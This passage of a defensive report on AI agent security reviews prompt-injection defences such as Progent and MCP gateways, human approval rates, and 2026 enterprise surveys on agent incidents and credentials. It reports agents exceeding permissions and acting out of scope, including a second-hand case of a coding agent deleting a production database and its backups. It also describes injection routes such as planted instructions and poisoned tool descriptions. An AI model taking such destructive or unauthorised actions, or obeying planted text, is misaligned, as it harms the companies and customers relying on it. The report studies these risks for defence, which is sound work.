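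CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems have mostly been tested against fixed attacks, as had the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security company LaunchSafe, therefore ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. They used AgentDojo and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded in 2.6 per cent of attempts.

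The adapted attack may have done worse than the ordinary one simply because it was a poor attack. It used a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish that such defences are harder to beat. There is still good reason to expect that they are. An attacker can get past a detector by rewording a request, but a rule in code blocks a forbidden call however the email is worded, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. The attacker may also be able to influence Progent's rules, because a language model writes them, even though ordinary code enforces them.

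A company can test enforcement without attacking the model. The benchmark in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* uses a script to issue the tool calls, so the result doesn't depend on whether some text fools a model. The support company could have a script try to send B's contract to A and confirm that the host refuses. Such a test finds rules that the host fails to enforce, but not harmful actions that no rule forbids.

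### Where the checks fit in MCP

*Governed MCP* (2026) points out that every tool call in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the same type of message, so a single gateway could check them all. But the specification doesn't require a host to make any such check. According to *AgentCap* (2026), MCP's authorisation rules also don't standardise how to check a call's purpose, the origin of its arguments, or forbidden combinations of tools. AgentCap adds these checks by giving each request its own limited authority, enforced in a layer around MCP.

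*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the catalogue before the model receives it, then checks permissions again when the model makes a call. The second check is necessary because a hijacked model can try to call a tool that wasn't in its catalogue.

A proxy can see calls and results but not how the model combined them. If the model rewords a paragraph from B's contract, a proxy that only compares texts may not recognise it in the reply. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* notes that the designers of one such system, ChainCaps, therefore limit their claims to data movements the proxy can see. The safer alternative is to treat each call as if it contained everything the agent had read, which blocks more legitimate work.

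With several agents, messages also have to carry the labels. Otherwise the billing agent's host should treat the intake agent's entire request as untrusted. The AgentDojo results for FIDES don't cover messages between agents, because the tests used a single planner. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description would enter the planning model's context as trusted text, so the company still has to pin the descriptions it has reviewed.

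### Human approval

A person who approves each call can catch mistakes that a policy allows. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined how often developers include this approval step. They collected 1,723 open-source host applications with at least ten stars from GitHub and had a language model classify each one from its code and documentation. Excluding cases where it was unsure, the model was 98.3 per cent accurate on 50 applications that the researchers had labelled by hand.

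Only 37.2 per cent of the applications paused tool calls until a person approved them. In the other 62.8 per cent, the model could run any tool that was switched on without approval. More applications, 77.2 per cent, had lists that let users switch servers or tools on and off, and 90.8 per cent kept logs, which help investigators afterwards but don't stop a call.

| Controls in the application | Share of applications |
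|---|---|
| Logs, a list of permitted tools, and approval | 32.3 per cent |
| Logs and a list, but no approval | 40.0 per cent |
| Logs only | 16.4 per cent |
| None of the three | 3.5 per cent |

The last two rows make up the 20.0 per cent of applications with no active control over tool calls (they don't sum exactly to 20.0 because of rounding). The remaining applications had other combinations.

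The 37.2 per cent figure probably overstates how often a person decides. Majeed and colleagues counted an application if its code contained an approval step, and some of these let the user choose "always allow" for a tool. But a missing approval step matters little if every tool only looks up public information. The study didn't assess how dangerous the tools were, but it cites an analysis by Stein, which found that tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The sample also leaves out companies' internal agents, which may have stricter controls.

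The study also found that 85.2 per cent of applications kept their list of servers in a file, sometimes alongside a database. The most common file name, mcp.json, appeared in only 30.7 per cent of the applications that used files. A security team therefore can't find all of a company's tool servers by searching for one file name, as it can with the files that list ordinary software packages. Requiring approval for each tool call also gives little protection if the agent can start a new server by editing such a file, as in Windsurf.

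Even a well-built approval step depends on the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose the support desk handles 300 emails a day and the agent makes four calls for each. An employee who had to approve every call would make 1,200 decisions a day. If the host asked only when a call failed the label check, and this happened once in every ten emails, the employee would make 30 decisions a day. The employee could then read each draft properly, but would no longer see the calls that passed the check, including any with false content that the policy allows.

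### Guidance and the five boundaries

Official guidance supports limits of this kind. David C argues that builders can only reduce the risk of a confused model, not eliminate it. If so, they have a strong reason to restrict what the model can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns about excessive privileges. Labels alone don't solve that problem, because an agent whose account can open every record still depends on the host getting every label right.

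NIST's initiative on agent standards lists identity and authorisation as a separate priority, and the label designs need both. A label that names customer A as a reader is useful only if the host can verify that it is writing to A. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a warning from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, that attackers can inject instructions into a model that screens for injections. A company should therefore not make a second model its only barrier before a sensitive action.

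No single design covers all five boundaries, so the support company would have to combine several. The table assumes the company also runs its tool servers in sandboxes and pins their descriptions.

| Boundary | Control that holds it | Failure left over | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users or tenants | Servers and memory stores look up data under the customer's verified identity | Harmful text in the customer's own files, and effects through shared databases | Customers have to sign in, and the agent learns less from other cases |
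| Sessions | A fresh context window for each case, with memory in fixed fields | An old email or document brings an instruction back | Customers have to repeat themselves |
| Tools | The host checks labels before each call | False content in permitted messages, and inferences from the agent's actions | Blocked tickets, more tokens and perhaps a rebuilt agent |
| Levels of privilege | The agent uses only rights that it shares with the user, and a person approves costly actions | A permitted action for a bad reason, such as the planted €400 refund | Employees handle the exceptions and may tire of approving |
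| Agents | Fixed message formats, labels that travel with messages, and separate accounts | Text that passes through tickets and other shared places | Details that fit no field are lost |

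## What enterprises report

Few companies appear to have all of these controls. The evidence comes mostly from surveys, and most of those published in 2026 came from companies that sell security or management software for agents. Their headline figures for the share of organisations that had an incident range from 33 to 88 per cent.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, found that 65 per cent of respondents had experienced an agent-related incident within a year. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) gives the same percentage, from a survey with the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). *The agent security gap*, based on the news site VentureBeat's own survey, reports 54 per cent. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reported 88 per cent in February, and its *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy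 AI Agents* (2026) reported 52 per cent in November. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* covers a survey by 1Password, and ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* covers one by Salt Security.

The table uses the wording of the published results, except for Gravitee's first survey, where it uses the question quoted in CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026).

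| Survey | Sponsor | Date | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, which also helped to write the questionnaire | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| EMA | Cequence Security | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope, near-misses included | 65% |
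| 1Password | 1Password | May and June 2026 | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms | A breach or security incident tied to overprivileged non-human identities | 33% of developers who use agents |
| VentureBeat | None named | June 2026 | 107 firms with more than 100 employees | A confirmed agent security incident or a near-miss | 54% |
| Gravitee, first survey | Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives in the US and UK | "Experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident | 88% |
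| Gravitee, third survey | Gravitee | October 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK | Had an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |
| Salt Security | Salt Security | Published October 2026 | Professionals at more than 380 organisations | Confirmed or suspected an agent action that nobody intended, expected or authorised | 49.8% |

### Why the rates differ

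Suppose the support agent copies a customer's home address into a ticket, and an employee deletes it ten minutes later. The company doesn't know whether an engineer read it before then. In Gravitee's first survey, the company would have to answer yes, because that survey counted suspected incidents. In VentureBeat's survey, it could report a near-miss. In 1Password's survey, the event would count only if someone blamed the agent's excessive rights. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, the answer would depend on whether the respondent considered ten minutes' exposure an incident.

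Near-misses make up more than half of EMA's 65 per cent. In 29 per cent of organisations, or about 59 of the 202, an agent's action had a measurable business impact such as data exposure, financial loss or disruption. Another 36 per cent caught the problem before it did damage. VentureBeat's 54 per cent likewise combines 18 per cent with a confirmed incident and 36 per cent with a near-miss. Near-misses are worth counting because they show that a control failed or nearly failed, but a reader who takes 65 per cent as the share of organisations harmed will have a figure more than twice the 29 per cent that EMA found.

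The identical 65 per cent figures from EMA and the Cloud Security Alliance therefore don't confirm each other. The Alliance reports that no respondent experienced "zero material business impact" from incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* lists the effects, from data exposure (61 per cent) to delays in services (31 per cent). Taken literally, the Alliance's claim would mean that harm was more than twice as common among its respondents as among EMA's. It seems more likely that the two groups understood the terms differently.

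Two surveys by the same organisation can also disagree. Six days before the Cloud Security Alliance published its survey for Token Security, it published *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity. In the Zenity survey, 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53 per cent had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, which a company does not necessarily call an incident.

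Broader survey wording tends to produce higher figures. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which three in four organisations had an AI-related security issue "or warning sign". About a quarter had experienced each of the more specific events, such as an agent accessing data it should not have seen or starting an action nobody had approved.

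The respondents differ too. According to Global Security Mag, EMA included organisations that were still evaluating agents, which have had less opportunity for an incident. In Salt Security's survey, 86.4 per cent of respondents had at least one agent running. If only those organisations could have had an unintended action, the rate among them would be about 58 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent of all respondents. 1Password's figure counts developers rather than companies, and several of them may work for the same company.

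In all these rates, an organisation with one agent also counts the same as one with hundreds. If each agent independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 37 agents would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one incident, and a company with 150 would have a 78 per cent chance. The share of organisations with incidents could therefore rise as they deploy more agents, even if each agent became safer.

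VentureBeat acknowledges that its respondents selected themselves and that its sample is directional rather than precise. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer such a survey. Most of the sponsors also benefit from alarming results, since they sell products that a worried reader might buy. That doesn't mean they invented anything, and the Alliance's own analysts processed the data in the survey for Token Security, but sponsors often choose the questions and the headline result.

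Undiscovered agents push the rates down, because a company can't report incidents caused by agents it doesn't know about. In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident in their view of the agents in their organisation, yet 82 per cent had discovered agents they hadn't known about. Together, the surveys are good evidence that incidents and near-misses are common among organisations that use agents, but averaging their percentages would not give a better estimate, because the surveys measure different things.

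### Did Gravitee's incident rate fall?

Gravitee's November announcement doesn't call the drop from 88 to 52 per cent an improvement, although it looks like a large one for ten months. Gravitee compares several results with April's, including preparedness and monitoring, but gives no earlier incident rate. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026), which appears to cover that second survey, gives no incident rate at all.

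The first question covered incidents that companies had "experienced or suspected", whereas the November announcement refers only to incidents they "had". If Gravitee removed suspected incidents from the question, that alone could explain the drop. But the announcement may have only shortened the question's wording. In March, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) had already shortened it this way, describing results from the first survey as incidents that firms "experienced".

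The sample also changed. The first survey reported results for five sectors, and the third added government and the public sector. This can't explain the whole difference, because the rate also fell within sectors, from 88.7 to 66 per cent in financial services and from more than 90 to 63 per cent in healthcare.

A real improvement of this size would be surprising, because between April and October the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7 to 16 per cent, while the share of agents that companies monitored and secured rose only from 56 to 57 per cent. Some answers in the third survey are also hard to reconcile. Although 52 per cent of respondents reported an incident in the past year, 58 per cent had at some point revoked an agent's access "during a live incident". Some of those incidents may have been older, or respondents may have understood "incident" more broadly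 in one answer than in the other. Without the full wording of both questions, the difference is not good evidence that incidents fell.

Others also repeated the first figure without its qualification. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* states that 88 per cent "reported" incidents and gives the sample as 919 people rather than 750.

### How many companies isolate their agents?

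In VentureBeat's June survey, 30 per cent of firms isolated their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. The share was 20 per cent among firms with more than 1,000 employees and 35 per cent among smaller ones, although the larger firms had more incidents and near-misses. Overall, more firms monitored what agents did (47 per cent) or enforced limited permissions while agents ran (49 per cent).

VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports a later survey in which even fewer respondents, 18 per cent, isolated their agents, while 65 per cent enforced permissions and 8 per cent did both. Companies rarely remove their sandboxes within a few months, so the lower figure probably reflects different respondents or a different question more than an actual decline.

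The 8 per cent is also odd. It means fewer than half of the firms that isolated agents also enforced permissions, compared with about 70 per cent of those that didn't. A company careful enough to build sandboxes would normally limit permissions too. Some respondents may have named only their main approach, in which case the survey understates how many firms do both.

Isolation also has a narrower meaning in these surveys than it does at the five boundaries. A firm that runs its support agent in a sandbox can answer yes even if the agent may still send one customer's contract to another customer through the reply tool. The 30 and 18 per cent figures are therefore shares of firms that confine certain processes. No comparable figure exists for how many firms keep customers' data apart.

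Several sponsors also asked how well companies can stop an agent that has already gone wrong.

| Survey | Ability | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32% |
| Salt Security | Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly in production | 17.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Automatically block an action that exceeds the agent's scope | 11% |
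| Gravitee, third survey | Revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% |

Five times as many organisations claim they can contain an agent automatically within minutes as claim they can revoke its access within an hour, although automatic containment should be harder. The samples and questions differ, but the size of the gap suggests that some respondents described what their products are supposed to do, while others described what their staff have managed in practice. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done, and only 30 per cent of organisations in a study reported by the Australian news agency AAP had robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions.

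### Credentials in practice

Of the 107 firms in the June survey, 74 (69 per cent) had at least some agents that shared credentials. In the later survey, summarised in VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, the share was nearly two-thirds.

The estimated share of organisations that give each agent its own identity is 17 per cent in Gravitee's third survey, 32 per cent in VentureBeat's, and about a third in a survey of nearly 9,000 people by Postman, which makes software for developing APIs. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that three in ten of Postman's respondents let agents use the credentials of ordinary API clients.

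VentureBeat's 32 per cent may be too high. It corresponds to about 34 firms, but VentureBeat counts only 22 as fully separated when it compares incident rates. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about a dozen apparently said both that every agent had its own identity and that some agents shared credentials. Without them, the figure would be about 21 per cent, close to Gravitee's.

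Another survey, summarised by Security Point Break (2026), found that 43 per cent of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and that 31 per cent had agents that sometimes worked under a human user's identity. Using a human's identity, like using a delegated token, makes an agent's actions look like an employee's. Of the organisations surveyed, 68 per cent could not very clearly tell agents' actions from employees'.

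Companies are much more confident about their agents' permissions than their practice justifies. In EMA's survey, 94 per cent of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent limited access this way. About a third (34 per cent) checked whether an agent was authorised when it tried to act. The others relied mostly on periodic reviews or permissions set once.

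Token Security examined agents directly instead of asking people about them. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) reports the company's finding that 51 per cent of the external actions of agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The company also found that 65.4 per cent of the chatbots had never been used, although their credentials still worked.

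Arrakis Security studied thousands of agents in its customers' live systems for 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), 76 per cent of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days but kept their credentials and connections. Some of these may run only once a quarter, but 44 per cent hadn't run for 180 days. Nineteen per cent had keys or tokens that never expire embedded in their configurations.

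Idle agents are a risk mainly because outsiders may still be able to start them. About a quarter of the agents that Arrakis classed as dormant accepted unsigned webhooks from outside. A webhook is a request to a web address that makes the agent run, and without a signature the agent can't verify who sent it. If a company replaced its support agent and forgot to disable the old one, someone who knew the address could start the old agent, which would still have its access to records.

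Unlike surveys, these measurements do not depend on respondents' memory or confidence. However, they cover only the customers of two security companies, each of which decided what to count as an exposure. The 51 and 19 per cent figures also have different bases, because Token Security counted actions and Arrakis counted agents.

### MCP servers and agents that call other agents

EMA found that 14 per cent of organisations let agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP without restriction. Most of the others limited connections to an approved list, but only 49 per cent of those with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. At most about 42 per cent of all organisations therefore had both a list and such a team (49 per cent of the remaining 86 per cent).

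In Salt Security's survey, 32.9 per cent of organisations had found within a year at least one MCP server that was unauthorised, unknown to the IT department or misconfigured. The true share is probably higher, because some organisations will have missed such servers. A company that searches carefully can therefore look worse in this statistic than one that doesn't search.

Connections between agents seem to be common. In Gravitee's October survey, 97 per cent of respondents ran agents that call other agents, and 40 per cent connected to agents at other organisations. Only 27 per cent had defined who is accountable along the chain. In Salt Security's survey, 76.8 per cent of organisations had agents that called other agents or tools that in turn call APIs. This figure therefore includes arrangements in which a single agent calls only tools.

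The evidence on agents that create other agents is thin. Claw Times, a little-known site that cites VentureBeat, attributes to Gravitee the finding that 25.5 per cent of deployed agents can create other agents and assign them tasks. It then restates this as a quarter of enterprises, which doesn't follow, because a few companies could own most of these agents or nearly every company could have one.

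None of these surveys has published results on memory stores, such as how many companies let customers share one or how often an old entry has misled an agent. They have also published nothing on the shape of communication graphs (which agents can reach which others). Gravitee's 97 per cent figure shows that nearly all respondents have links between agents, but not whether an agent that reads strangers' email can reach one that holds customer records. The attack rates for memory stores and communication graphs come from laboratory tests, and nobody knows how many companies use the designs that did badly in them.

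### What companies say went wrong

Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of their own failures. Asana told customers about its data exposure without explaining the coding error, and outside researchers found and publicised ForcedLeak and the ServiceNow case.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, examined several agents over six months. The team's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the most common failure was a lack of control over who could use an agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent and often extract them for use elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to attack.

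This problem is simpler than most attacks in the research literature, and easier to fix. Any colleague can misuse the agent as a confused deputy without planting an instruction. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to the current user's. The team doesn't say how many agents it tested, so its ranking of failures reflects expert experience rather than measured rates.

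Two of 1Password's respondents described failures that involved no attacker. At one mid-sized company, an agent with overly broad permissions took data from the wrong system, which led to inaccurate reports that were hard to trace. At another, an agent used an expired credential and nobody knew until a major outage. The respondent said the cause took a long time to find because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent". Both respondents are anonymous, and the second failure isn't clearly one of isolation, but a test with planted instructions would never find either fault.

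SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* mentions an April 2026 case in which a Cursor agent running on Claude encountered a credential mismatch and deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. This is a brief, second-hand account in an opinion column. If it is accurate, whoever assigned the agent's permissions made a mistake by letting it delete both the database and its backups, whatever led the model to do so.

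### What self-reports can show about cause

1Password's survey comes closest to a figure for indirect prompt injection in ordinary use. Of the developers surveyed, 47 per cent had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions in a web page, document, email or tool result. Some of these cases may not have been attacks, because an agent can also follow a harmless instruction meant for someone else, such as a step in an old installation guide. 1Password's Jason Meller similarly says that the agent often hasn't been tricked and is carrying out a request that has dangerous consequences.

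VentureBeat's June survey offers the most direct comparison between how firms assign credentials to agents and whether they have incidents. Among firms where agents shared credentials, 47 of 74 (63.5 per cent) had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of 22 (40.9 per cent) where every agent had its own limited identity. VentureBeat calls this an association rather than proven causation, but writes that the difference of 23 percentage points "suggests significance".

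The 23-point gap is based on too few firms to be reliable. Even if the firms were a random sample, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 46 percentage points. If two more of the 22 firms had reported an incident, the gap would have been 14 points.

A larger sample would not rule out other explanations. A firm with hundreds of agents has more opportunities for an incident and also finds it harder to manage a separate identity for each agent. The order of events is also unclear, since a firm may tighten its controls because of an incident. In the same survey, 42.1 per cent of firms that had experienced an incident or near-miss planned to adopt, add or replace security tools within 90 days, compared with 14.0 per cent of the others. A survey taken after those purchases could find more incidents among firms with the tools, even if the incidents came first.

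In Gravitee's third survey, financial services had the strongest controls of any sector and also the most incidents. Firms in that sector may run more agents, attract more attackers or notice more of what goes wrong, so the result is not a reason to weaken controls. Similar differences between firms could also explain a survey result that seems to show that a control works.

Separate credentials should reduce damage, because a stolen key then opens fewer systems, but the surveys add little evidence for this. To test it, a study would have to record each company's controls first, then count incidents over time under one definition and relative to the number of agents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, acknowledges in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that no large study yet compares incident rates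 over time between organisations that follow specific technical frameworks and those that rely on broader governance.

Many companies also lack the records to support their own explanations of incidents. Only 12.5 per cent of organisations in Salt Security's survey could follow every agent's work from the first instruction through the tool calls to the result. In Gravitee's survey, one in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. The others may well be right when they attribute an incident to excessive permissions or a planted instruction, but they are working from incomplete records.
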